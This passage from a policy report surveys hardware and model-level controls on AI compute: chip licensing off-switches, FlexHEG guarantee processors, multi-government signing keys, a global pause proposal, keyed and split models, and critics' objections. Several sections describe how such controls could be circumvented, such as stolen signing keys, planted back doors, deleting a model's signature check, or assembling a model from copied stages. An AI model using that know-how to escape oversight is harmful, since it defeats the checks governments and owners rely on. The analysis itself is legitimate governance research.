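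RAND's fallback of slowing chips to 1 percent of their normal speed would prevent large training runs nearly as well as a complete stop. The 10,000 chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and need about eight years to reach 10²⁵ operations. But they would still do the work of 100 unrestricted chips, which might be enough to run a stolen model for some users.

### FlexHEG and licenses for particular actions

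A plain off-switch treats all work alike. A weather simulation and the training of a dangerous model use up the same allowance, and refusing to renew it stops both. FlexHEG would let an authorizer be more selective.

The idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two conditions: nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently ruining the device, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the concept in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (August 2024). In a fuller report in April 2025, Petrie and colleagues warned that early versions might have to compromise on both security and the sophistication of the rules.

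A FlexHEG device is a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block it. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the device's secret keys and may also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The designers keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

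Because the guarantee processor has access to the data and instructions, it can apply rules to particular kinds of computation. For example, a rule might require a license for training runs above some size. Large runs involve thousands of chips, so no single device can measure a whole run. Each guarantee processor would attach to its intermediate results a signed record of how much computation went into them. If three devices contribute *X*, *Y* and *Z* operations to a result, the record passed on shows *X* + *Y* + *Z*. When the total reaches the limit, the devices can block the next step unless they hold a current license, while smaller jobs continue without one.

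When its license expires, a chip could also limit what it runs instead of shutting off. Petrie and colleagues describe "baseline rulesets", simple and fairly restrictive rules that a device could fall back on when its license or its full set of rules expires. A baseline might allow only small clusters of chips, or permit certain kinds of work permanently. Refusing to renew licenses could then stop a company's largest training run without shutting down a university's simulations.

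FlexHEG devices could also limit what a developer does with its own model. They could encrypt the weights before exporting them, so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. The developer would then never hold an unprotected copy, and could run the model only on devices that enforced the agreed safeguards. A plain off-switch would not ensure this, nor would a developer's promise to keep its weights on secure servers.

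The devices would need new firmware regularly to repair flaws and receive new rules. The three-month interval that Petrie and colleagues suggest would be slow as an emergency control, because 10,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, on the assumptions used above. But the rule-makers could shorten the interval if the danger grew.

An automatic rule can use only what the guarantee processor can measure. Petrie and colleagues point out that a search for software flaws looks the same whether the person running it wants to repair or exploit them. An authorizer who issues ordinary licenses can consider an inspection, an intelligence report or a customer's history. The two approaches can work together, with the device identifying large runs and people deciding whether to license them.

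FlexHEG is also harder to build than an off-switch. Ansari finds that FlexHEG's single enclosure is easier to protect physically than the off-switch's thousands of exposed blocks, but it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much performance the chip would lose when all its traffic passes through another processor. For the near term, Ansari suggests adapting chips' existing performance counters. These would be enough for domestic rules if cloud companies cooperate, while enclosed processors would suit international agreements, where the parties trust each other less.

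### Permission from several governments

Governments may not want a rival to control their chips alone. Petrie and colleagues propose that several of them hold signing keys. Suppose *n* governments each have a key and a license needs *k* signatures. The chips then stop when *n* − *k* + 1 governments withhold theirs, while a thief needs *k* keys to forge a license. With five governments, the choices look like this:

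| Signatures required | Refusals that stop the chips | Keys a thief must obtain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring more signatures makes theft harder, but it also reduces the number of governments needed to shut down everyone's chips. If all five governments must sign, any one of them can stop the others' chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, each government can keep its own chips running even if the other four object. A majority rule avoids both extremes but lets three governments overrule two.

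A government could also stop the chips by accident if its signing service broke down, and Ansari lists how to handle unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems. No prototype exists for joint approval of training runs, and Ansari rates it "speculative", the lowest of four readiness levels.

Governments could require several signatures on new rules as well as on licenses. Petrie and colleagues think this would make it hard for even a powerful state to abandon an agreement alone, though a country that can make chips could still leave gradually by producing ones without FlexHEG. They also used a simple game-theory model to study whether states would want to leave, and found that an agreement could hold if cheating gave a state at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race for dominance, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and states did not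 value victory at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

By a rough calculation, these numbers make cheating about as attractive as staying in the agreement. Let the existing balance be worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. A state that cheats avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9 and then wins with probability 0.75, so its expected value is 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, almost the same as the 1 it gets by staying. If other states detect cheating sooner and the probability of winning falls to 0.6, the expected value drops to 0.81. The agreement therefore depends heavily on quick detection, which the chips' own records could help provide.

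### The "pause button"

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would use such controls to halt the training of dangerous models worldwide. An international agreement would cap the computation used in training. Chips would need licenses from a regulator or treaty body, which could enforce a pause by refusing licenses for runs above the cap.

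Licenses alone wouldn't be enough, because a developer might obtain chips that don't need them. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore add a global registry of chips, identity checks on buyers, and limits on exports and production. They compare licensing to withholding tax from wages, which prevents most violations, and inspections to tax audits, which find those that remain.

The proposal mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling for a training run, and 10²⁰ operations per second as a figure for cluster capacity, or about 100,000 chips like those in the example above. Any fixed ceiling becomes looser over time, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Experts would therefore revise the ceiling regularly, lowering it if a new model matched the best existing ones on a broad set of tests after less training. A licensing body could apply the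 lower ceiling when chips next renewed their licenses, whereas a limit fixed permanently in the hardware would become outdated.

The pause would affect only chips with the lock, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would stay in service for a substantial period. Luke Emberson and David Owen, whom Petrie cites, estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would make up half of the total after ten months and under 4 percent after four years. But they could still do as much computation as before for as long as they kept working.

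Ansari reports that Aarne, Fist and Withers allow 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide enough deployment. A program that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that leading laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that forecast is right, a first pause would have to rely on export controls, inspections and cloud companies' power to refuse customers, all of which Ansari rates as usable now.

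## The case for building the lock into the model

A lock on a chip can't stop a model from running on chips without one, and a developer's server protects only the copies of a model that stay on it. Some researchers want to build the need for permission into the model itself, so that a copied file is of little use without permission on any hardware.

Encrypting the model file is not enough, because a device that decrypts the weights must also store the key, as *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) points out. Designers have therefore looked for other things to withhold, such as the correct order of the weights or a small part of the network that runs elsewhere.

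### Why release a locked model

A developer who fears misuse can train the dangerous abilities out of a model or keep its weights on private servers. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) object to both approaches in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*. Suppressing an ability takes it away from every user because a few might misuse it, and jailbreaks may still bring it back. Keeping the weights private hinders outside research and prevents organizations with sensitive data from running the model on their own machines. The owner of a locked model could release it to everyone and still choose who may use its sensitive abilities. For example, an approved virologist might get a key that unlocks the model's advanced virology abilities, while the public used the same file for other work.

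Other supporters are more concerned with money. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers have no good way to earn money from weights they publish, so the world gets too little open innovation. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) aims to cut the cost of cloud servers by moving most of the computation to cheaper machines, including customers' laptops and phones, without giving the model away.

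Researchers have done more work on watermarks than on locks. A watermark is a hidden mark that helps an owner prove a model is theirs after someone has taken it, but it does not stop the thief from using the model. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of work on image and video models, finds that methods for locking a model in advance remain much less developed.

### Networks that need a secret key

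El Feghali and colleagues' "tiered language models" contain two versions in one set of weights. Anyone can download the weights and run the public version as is. A user with the secret key, which lists neurons and attention heads that have to swap places, can make the swaps and get a second version with more abilities. The swapped neurons and attention heads (the components that relate the words of a text to each other) contain about 5 percent of the weights.

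Swapping pieces of an ordinary model would ruin it, so the developer has to train both versions together from the start.

1. The developer trains the model on public text in both arrangements. Only the keyed version can adjust the movable weights, so the public version learns to rely on the other 95 percent.
2. The developer freezes that 95 percent and trains the movable weights on private material, using the keyed arrangement. A penalty discourages any change in how the public version behaves.

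El Feghali and colleagues tried this on models with 180 million and 650 million weights. The keyed version of the larger model learned Spanish, while the public version got no better at Spanish and no worse at English. In a test of following instructions, the keyed version's win rate rose from about 50 percent to over 85 percent, and the public version's fell to about 15 percent. The smaller model memorized 400 invented biographies, which it recalled perfectly with the full key. It recalled none without the key, and even 85 percent of the key was almost useless.

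The lock added little computation to training. Updating the keyed version at every twentieth step increased computation by about 5 percent, and the public version needed about 6 percent more steps to match an ordinary model. Both versions have the same number of weights, so they should run at the same speed.

The key for the larger model takes up about 13 kilobytes, and El Feghali and colleagues calculate that a model with 200 billion weights would need a key of about half a megabyte. A file this small is easy to send to an approved user and easy for that user to pass on. The owner can refuse the key to new applicants but cannot take it back from people who already have it.

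*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the key inside the AI accelerator, where users cannot read it. The method alters an existing model, without retraining, so that it works only if a small circuit in the chip shuffles some of one layer's intermediate results in a particular way. Users hold the complete altered file but need a chip that contains the key to run it properly. In tests on four language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, wrong keys made the models unusable. A 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1 percent to the computation. The method requires chips with the extra circuit, but Li and colleagues ran their tests on an ordinary graphics processor.

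According to *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, the field still lacks a lock that ties a model to one device and works on unmodified, widely sold hardware. One idea is to use tiny physical differences between devices as fingerprints, so that no device has to store a key.

Customers also want to fine-tune the models they license, but fine-tuning can weaken the lock. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) addresses this problem by confining every authorized change to the key, which consists of some of the model's most important weights. Without the key, accuracy fell almost to chance. The paper left large language models to future work.

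### Models with an essential part elsewhere

A split model keeps an essential part where the user cannot read it and uses that part to produce every answer. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for phones and personal computers. Many of these devices have a trusted execution environment, but running a whole language model inside it would take about 50 times as long as usual. CoreGuard leaves nearly all the work to the device's main processors and keeps a secret ordering in the protected environment.

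Suppose a neuron should compute 2*a* + 3*b* + 5*c*. For the inputs *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 3, the correct result is 23. CoreGuard stores the neuron's weights in a scrambled order, such as 5, 2, 3, so the neuron gives 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 18. If the protected environment first puts the inputs into the matching order *c*, *a*, *b*, the neuron gives the correct result, 5 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 23.

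For a whole layer, let *x* be the list of inputs, *W* the table of weights and *π* the secret reordering. The user holds *π*ᵀ*W*, where *π*ᵀ undoes *π*. The protected environment supplies *xπ*, and the layer computes *xππ*ᵀ*W* = *xW*, which is the correct result. In Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, *x* has 4,096 entries, so the number of possible orders has about 13,000 digits.

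The protected environment has to authorize each computation only once, near the middle of the network. After that, each layer outputs its results in the scrambled order the next layer needs. The environment also adds random noise to the data it sends out and removes it afterwards, so nobody can find the ordering by comparing inputs with outputs.

Li and colleagues tested CoreGuard on four models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using questions on mathematics, databases, medicine and reading comprehension. Without authorization, every model scored zero on every test. With authorization, the scores stayed within half a percentage point of the original model's.

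With CoreGuard, the protected environment did about 0.00025 percent of the computation for Llama 3 8B. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) from a 128-token input required transferring about 20 megabytes between the environment and the graphics processor, compared with 1.3 gigabytes for an earlier design, ShadowNet. At one gigabyte per second, which Li and colleagues give as typical for phones, the transfers would take about 0.02 seconds with CoreGuard and 1.3 seconds with ShadowNet. These estimates come from counting operations and transfers, not from timing a phone.

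A similar design in *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) took on average 1.49 times as long as an unprotected model, while running everything in the protected environment took 112 times as long. Servers have much faster protected environments. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested models with 7 to 70 billion weights in these environments and found that throughput fell by less than 10 percent and delays rose by less than 20 percent. Speed is therefore a stronger reason to split a model on a phone than on a server.

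CoreGuard makes the model depend on a particular device. The device's protected environment authorizes each answer without contacting the model's owner, so the published design gives the owner no way to withdraw consent later.

SLIP can put the essential part on the owner's server instead. It divides some of the model's weight tables into a small portion that holds most of the value, which stays on the server, and a large portion that requires most of the computation, which goes to the user's machine. The two machines exchange intermediate results for every answer, and the server masks its results with noise. Refael and colleagues suggest that the server do at most about a tenth of the computation. They report no loss of accuracy and little extra delay. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) added formal security proofs.

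With SLIP, an owner can stop the model by declining to answer the next request. The user still needs a working connection, which is the main drawback of keeping the weights on a server. The design may also fail to protect private data, because in its formal description both sides receive the user's input. Its main advantage over an ordinary server is that the owner pays for less computation.

The largest model in this line of work is Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion weights. In *Position*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) hid only the two layers nearest its input in secure hardware and left the rest open for customers to fine-tune on their own data. This made the model about as hard to imitate as hiding all of it would have. Hiding the two layers nearest the output instead gave much weaker protection.

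### Models that nobody holds in full

Splitting can also protect a model from the people who run it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) describes a hypothetical group of participants who pool their computers to train a model and earn credentials to use it in proportion to the computing power they contribute. The credentials have value only if nobody can obtain a full copy of the model, because anyone who had one could run it more cheaply in one place.

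*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent any participant from collecting the whole model. Each participant holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers, and passes its results to whoever holds the next. A thief could still leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage, so the group keeps changing the stages so that those copied at different times do not work together.

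In a toy model with two stages, the first stage multiplies its input by 4 and the second multiplies the result by 3, so together they multiply by 12. The group picks a random number, say 2, then multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second by it. The stages now multiply by 8 and 1.5, which still gives 12 overall. When the group repeats this with the number 5, the stages multiply by 40 and 0.3. A thief who combines the earlier first stage with the latest second stage gets 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 instead of 12.

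The real design uses random invertible matrices in place of random numbers. If *V* is the last weight matrix of one stage and *U* is the first of the next, the participants replace them with *VT* and *T*⁻¹*U*, where *T* is a random invertible matrix. *T* and *T*⁻¹ cancel when the two are multiplied, so the model's answers stay the same. The participants then discard *T*.

Long and colleagues tried this on models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text as well as before, as long as the system kept a high-precision copy of the weights to prevent rounding errors from building up. With a change every 30 seconds, answers took about 3 percent longer, and the system used 0.1 percent more bandwidth and 10 percent more graphics memory. Making the changes during training lengthened it by 1.6 percent.

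All these tests simulated the group on one machine. Running a model across many distant computers can be slow even without these overheads. Long and colleagues cite an earlier system, Petals, that reached six tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model.

This arrangement makes each user depend on the group, but it may leave outsiders with less control. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which might help people offer harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied set of participants monitor the model and enforce rules on its use. A government would then need enough participants to cooperate, whereas it can give an order to one company when the weights are on that company's servers.

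### Approval for each use

Cheng and colleagues' proposal, called OML ("open-access, monetizable and loyal"), comes closest to a model file that anyone can hold but nobody can use without continuing permission. In its ideal form, the user has the whole model and runs it locally. For each question, the user's computer sends the owner a short code derived from the question, and this code need not reveal the question's text. If the owner approves, they return a signed token that works only for that question. The model gives a good answer if it receives the token with the question, and a poor one otherwise.

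It is difficult to make the model need the token. A simple version would put a signature check in front of an ordinary model, but a user who holds the whole file could delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the check into the network so that removing it would cost as much as training the model again. They compare several ways to enforce the owner's approval.

| Method | Extra cost of running the model | Main drawback |
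|---|---|---|
| Disguise the check within the model's code | Almost none | A skilled user may find and remove it |
| Run the model in a trusted execution environment | Moderate | The owner has to trust the hardware |
| Compute on encrypted data, with only the owner able to decrypt answers | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times the computation | Too slow for a full language model |
| Look for unapproved use afterwards (OML 1.0) | Low | It does not block the unapproved use |

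Cheng and colleagues also prove that no version can be perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved answers, because the answers alone would eventually reveal how the model behaves. An owner therefore has to limit how many answers it approves.

OML 1.0, the version they built, relies on contracts and detection. A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs a license, puts down a deposit and downloads the weights. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) explains that the company must then request permission from a central platform for every query. Before release, the owner trains the model to give particular answers to secret test questions. Independent checkers ask the company's public service these questions. If the service gives the expected answer and the platform has no record of granting permission, the company loses its deposit.

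If a company skips permission for a fraction *α* of its queries, it escapes detection in *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *α*)ⁿ. A company that skips permission for 10 percent of its queries would escape detection in 50 tests about 0.5 percent of the time. In an experiment on a model with about 7 billion weights, the developers could insert around 1,000 test questions with almost no loss of accuracy. At least about half of them remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

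The checks give a business that offers the model as a public service a reason to keep asking the owner for permission. They give much less reason to someone who runs the model privately, because checkers have no service to query. In both cases, the model still works if the owner refuses permission.

### The size of the models tested

No published test of these designs used a model the size of today's leading systems. The largest model tested, Llama 2 70B, dates from 2023. *Identity Lock* (2025) describes a lock on a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which answered properly only when the user began with the right "wake words". The researchers fine-tuned that model through OpenAI's interface and never had its weights, so the result does not show that a copy of the weights would be useless.

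The tiered models are the furthest from that size. The larger one was trained on about 65 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1/40,000 of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. El Feghali and colleagues used invented biographies and Spanish as substitutes for dangerous abilities because they could not test such abilities directly in models this small. They warn that in larger models, abilities might leak from the keyed version to the public one in new ways.

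Testing their method on a leading model would mean training one from scratch with the lock in place. CoreGuard, LLA and Long and colleagues' changing stages can be applied to existing models, so testing them at a larger scale would cost far less.

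## The case against built-in off-switches, and the replies

A lock inside chips affects everyone who depends on those chips, whatever software they run, rather than just the users of one model. Nvidia, the Chinese government and independent critics have objected to such locks, and the people who design them have answers to some of the objections.

### China's questions about the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip sold in China. The regulator told the company to explain the chip's security risks and submit supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator was looking for back doors, which are hidden ways around a system's normal protections.

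Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the regulator's statement in English. The statement cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also cited American AI experts, who had reportedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It named no specific flaw in the H20. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

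### Nvidia's statement and the Clipper chip

Within a week Nvidia published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies its author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. The post was also a reply to people in Washington who wanted the government to require hardware kill switches.

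Reber's main argument is that a built-in way to disable a chip is a vulnerability, whoever is supposed to control it. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked together to remove the danger. Requiring a kill switch would make companies build in a weakness on purpose, which Reber calls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security uses several layers of protection so that no one failure can shut a system down, but a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so the damage could spread far beyond AI companies.

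Reber rejects the comparison between kill switches in chips and the features that let people find or erase their phones remotely, because the phone features are optional and the owner controls them. Reber argues that a chip with a kill switch is more like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

The post's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993. The chip offered strong encryption but used key escrow, in which an outside party keeps copies of the keys so that the government can read the messages. According to Nvidia, researchers found basic flaws that could have let attackers tamper with the system. Nvidia also says that the centralized arrangement created weaknesses adversaries could exploit, and that the government's access alone made users distrust the system.

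The comparison with key escrow is only partly apt. An escrowed key can decrypt private messages. A stolen key for signing chip licenses would let a thief run locked chips, but not read their owners' data. The two systems are more alike in their other problems, since both depend on a few valuable keys and require users to trust whoever keeps them.

Much of the post is also about secret controls, but the controls in the published proposals would not be secret. CNAS says chip governance needs neither hidden monitoring nor insecure back doors. The bill in Congress that worried Beijing also did not require an off-switch, according to the text quoted by the Center for AI Safety, one of its supporters. Disclosing the controls doesn't answer the parking-brake objection, though, because a driver who knows about the dealer's remote control still can't drive when the dealer disapproves.

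### A target for attackers

An attacker might target a licensing system either to run chips without permission or to stop chips that have it. Reber is mostly worried about the second.

A deadman's switch gives some protection against hackers who want to shut down the chips, because there is no "off" command for them to send. They have to destroy the signing keys, take over the authorizer, or block new licenses until the old ones run out. Licenses that last several days give the defenders some time to respond.

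The off-switch circuits could themselves contain a security flaw. One of Petrie's security goals is that nobody should be able to use them to stop lawful work, leak data or alter a chip's results, but no one has yet built the chip and shown that it meets this goal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on the FlexHEG design, considers a government that secretly finds one flaw and uses it to quickly compromise a very large number of devices.

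Someone could also plant a back door while a chip is being designed or made. To catch this, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. Sampling works well against widespread tampering. If an attacker altered 1 percent of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. If the attacker altered only one chip in 10,000, the chance would be about 3 percent.

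The damage from stolen keys is easier to limit. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. With ten equal batches, a thief who stole one key could unlock only a tenth of the chips, but if the authorizer stored all ten keys together, a thief might get them all. The matching public keys are also part of the chips' wiring, so nobody could revoke a stolen key on chips already sold. The thief could keep signing licenses for that batch until the chips wore out, unless other locks in the same chips used different keys.

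These measures leave less to attack, but a chip without a lock has no licensing system to attack at all. Whether the added risk is worth it depends on how dangerous unlicensed AI work would be. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, doubted that larger models were more dangerous and complained that people usually assumed it without data. Two years later, Anthropic kept a model from the public because of its hacking ability, which makes that doubt harder to sustain.

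### Lost keys and broken connections

If every copy of the signing keys were destroyed, the chips would stop for good when their last licenses ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, holding the keys in tamper-resistant devices, and strictly controlling who can enter the buildings.

Backing up a key makes it less likely to be lost but more likely to be stolen. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed and a 1 percent chance of being stolen, and that these events are independent. With three copies, the chance of losing them all falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, while the chance that a thief gets at least one rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent. Encrypting the backups and requiring more than one signature both reduce the risk from theft. The independence assumption is optimistic, because one careless administrator might have access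 to all three copies.

Broken connections are a more ordinary danger. An owner whose cable fails loses one data center, but a failure at the authorizer can affect every owner. If a million chips had seven-day licenses that expired at evenly spread times, and each chip renewed only at the last moment, a one-day outage at the authorizer would stop about 143,000 of them. None would stop if every chip renewed at least a day early.

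Carrying licenses by hand, Petrie's last resort, also looks practical. A data center with 10,000 chips, each containing 1,000 security blocks, would have to send out 100 to 200 megabytes of requests. The signed licenses would total less than a gigabyte, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Hand delivery gets around a network failure, but it doesn't help if the authorizer's own signing system has failed.

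A narrower rule would also expose fewer people to these failures. CNAS wants locks mainly on the specialized data-center chips that US export controls already cover, which would leave out the game consoles and casino machines on Nvidia's list. Hospitals could still be exposed, because a scanner that contains no locked chip might send its images to an AI service that runs on thousands of them.

The replies are fairly good on accidental shutdowns. Backups, early renewal and long licenses are ordinary engineering, and an authorizer could test them before anyone relied on them. However, long licenses also delay a deliberate stop.

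### What the authorizer learns

O'Gara and colleagues list privacy as one of the unsolved problems with hardware controls. Companies have trade secrets on their AI chips, and a mechanism that checks how the chips are used might expose those secrets to a regulator or a thief.

To issue a plain license, the authorizer has to know which chip it is for, but not what the chip is computing. But if each license covers a fixed amount of work, the authorizer can tell how busy the chips are from the number of requests. That could reveal when a company has begun a large training run, which the company might not want a foreign government to know.

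Another worry is that the requests could leak an owner's data. In Petrie's main design, each request is made of random numbers, which an owner can't easily distinguish from encrypted data. A few kilobytes could hold a password, though far too little of a large model to matter. Petrie also describes a block that numbers its requests in order instead, because random number generators are hard to check. This version might also reassure a suspicious owner, who could predict every request and confirm that nothing else was leaving the building. It needs about 2,000 bits of write-once memory for five years of daily licenses.

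Rules about particular kinds of work require more information. Supporters reply that a chip can prove a specific claim without revealing the data behind it. For example, CNAS says a developer could prove how much computation or which dataset a training run used. Ammann and Dalrymple suggest in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that a developer could prove in the same way that a model had passed certain safety tests.

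CNAS's version relies on a trusted execution environment to keep the data private, and Rohlf points out that these environments often have the same kinds of software flaws as ordinary operating systems. An owner who cares most about privacy might therefore prefer the crude off-switch, because it receives no information about the work it stops.

### Buyers who turn to other chips

Rohlf's most serious objection is that unless every sufficiently powerful chip has a lock, an adversary will use the chips that don't. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, adds that locks would encourage other countries to make chips without them. China has treated American export controls as a reason to develop its own chips. India, China and the European Union have all supported RISC-V, an open standard for processor design, partly to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers.

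The case of the memory-chip maker Micron shows how much a supplier can lose when a government stops trusting it. China's regulator opened a security review of Micron in March 2023 and failed the company less than two months later. According to Geopolitechs, some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them, which hurt Micron's revenue in China.

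The H20 is less clear evidence. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by August 12, 2025, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging its use, especially for government and national security work. Fear of a remote shutdown may have been one reason. But US officials had also publicly described the H20 as not advanced and said that selling it might hold back Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei. Geopolitechs says these remarks had already made people in China more skeptical of the chip.

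The episode shows that a company can come under suspicion without selling a lock. Nvidia denied having one and still had to answer to the regulator. Its denials have also become harder to rely on. Kahan (2026), writing for the Israeli news site ynet, reported in November that a member of the US Congress said Nvidia representatives had privately admitted the company could track its chips' locations, contrary to its public position. Tracking a chip is different from disabling it, but a buyer who already fears tracking is unlikely to accept Nvidia's word alone that it cannot disable the chips.

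*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes replacing such assurances with fully open-source designs that any country can inspect. An inspector could then compare a sample of delivered chips with the published design. These checks don't resolve Vipra's objection that if the United States imposed the locks, other countries could not verify that it wasn't also making unlocked chips for itself.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* replies that a lock might reopen markets closed by export rules, but this commercial argument holds only for some buyers. For customers who can't legally buy an unlocked chip, a locked one could well be better than nothing. Buyers in friendly countries can already import the same chip without a lock, so they would only lose by the change.

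If all the supplier countries required the lock, that buyer could not get cutting-edge chips without it. CNAS recommends agreeing on standards with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. This answers Rohlf's objection until another country learns to make such chips, but it also gives other countries a strong reason to learn sooner.

### Who should be able to refuse

Vipra's deepest objection, which would apply even to a lock that never failed or leaked anything, is "function creep", the spread of a technology beyond its original purpose. For example, police may introduce facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. A government with working chip locks could stop any computing it found inconvenient, including that of companies competing with its favorites. Chipmakers might gain similar power over their customers. Vipra compares this with the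 digital locks on films and other media, which have made it hard for customers to switch sellers.

The designers' plans make this worry more credible. CNAS would install the locks before deciding how to use them, and Petrie suggests that future versions might allow a chip to run only particular models or approved kinds of work. A government could introduce a lock to deter smugglers. If the hardware already supported such rules, its successor could use the same lock, without changing the hardware, to decide which models a university may study.

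*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accepts that an authority could use licenses to restrict particular users' chips arbitrarily. Some arrangements would limit this power. In one, whoever runs the licensing servers has some control over where chips work but can't single out individual devices.

Licensing that doesn't single out devices has a drawback, because sometimes particular devices need to be shut off. Suppose a government that has signed an agreement on AI hides some of its chips and claims to have lost them. The other parties can't prove that it is lying, but they don't need to if they can refuse licenses to those particular chips. The same power would let an authority target the chips of a newspaper or a political opponent.

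The designers' main reply to concerns about abuse is to split the signing keys among several governments. This would stop one government from acting alone, if no single signature is decisive. But it protects only countries that hold keys or have an ally that does. Vipra objects that the United States could impose locks on the whole world, since the production of every advanced AI chip depends on American technology. Giving keys to five governments would be better than giving them to one, but most countries would still have no vote.

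Rival countries might not agree to share the keys. Supporters hope that chips able to verify compliance with an agreement would make agreements easier to reach, but Vipra cites international relations research finding that countries need some trust before they will sign anything. Ansari, who is more sympathetic to hardware controls, also lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to them.

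The proposals give less guidance on how an authority should decide whether to grant a license. Cryptography can establish who refused one, but not whether the refusal was fair. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have the licensing body weigh current risk, legal status and compliance with safety rules, but officials could disagree about all three. Petrie explicitly leaves the question of how to decide out of the off-switch paper.

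A right of appeal would help, but it is hard to combine with licenses that expire. If a company has daily licenses and an appeal takes a month, its chips will stand idle for most of that month even if it wins. The authority could keep renewing the licenses until the appeal is over, which would be fairer to an innocent company but would also give a guilty one time to finish its training run.

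## Essential part or removable check: the comparison with nanotechnology

An owner who can remove the lock from a machine can run it without a license, however fairly the authorizer decides. How hard the lock is to remove depends partly on how the designer made the machine dependent on authorization. The designer can build a complete machine and add a check that stops it when authorization is missing, or leave out something the machine needs and keep supplying it from outside. In the 1990s, nanotechnology researchers favored the second approach for controlling tiny self-copying machines.

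### The fear of runaway replicators

Molecular nanotechnology means building objects by putting individual molecules in exactly the right places. K. Eric Drexler made the idea widely known in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He described an "assembler", a robot the size of a bacterium that would join molecules into products. A single assembler would make very little, so it would first have to make more assemblers. If each one took an hour to build a copy of itself, one assembler would become about 17 million in a day.

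This growth would be dangerous if nobody could stop it. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about a later paper by Drexler, describes what a runaway machine would need: complete instructions for copying itself, the ability to use living matter as raw material, and a way to move around. Without built-in limits, such machines could keep multiplying, a scenario called "grey goo".

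The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought people could respond if self-replicating machines spread destruction outward from one place, because tiny machines travel slowly. Kurzweil (2006) worried more about machines that first spread thinly through the living world, using one in a thousand trillion of its carbon atoms, before multiplying in place. He estimated that they could then destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. That implies about 50 doublings, one every 108 seconds, which leaves no time to design a defense.

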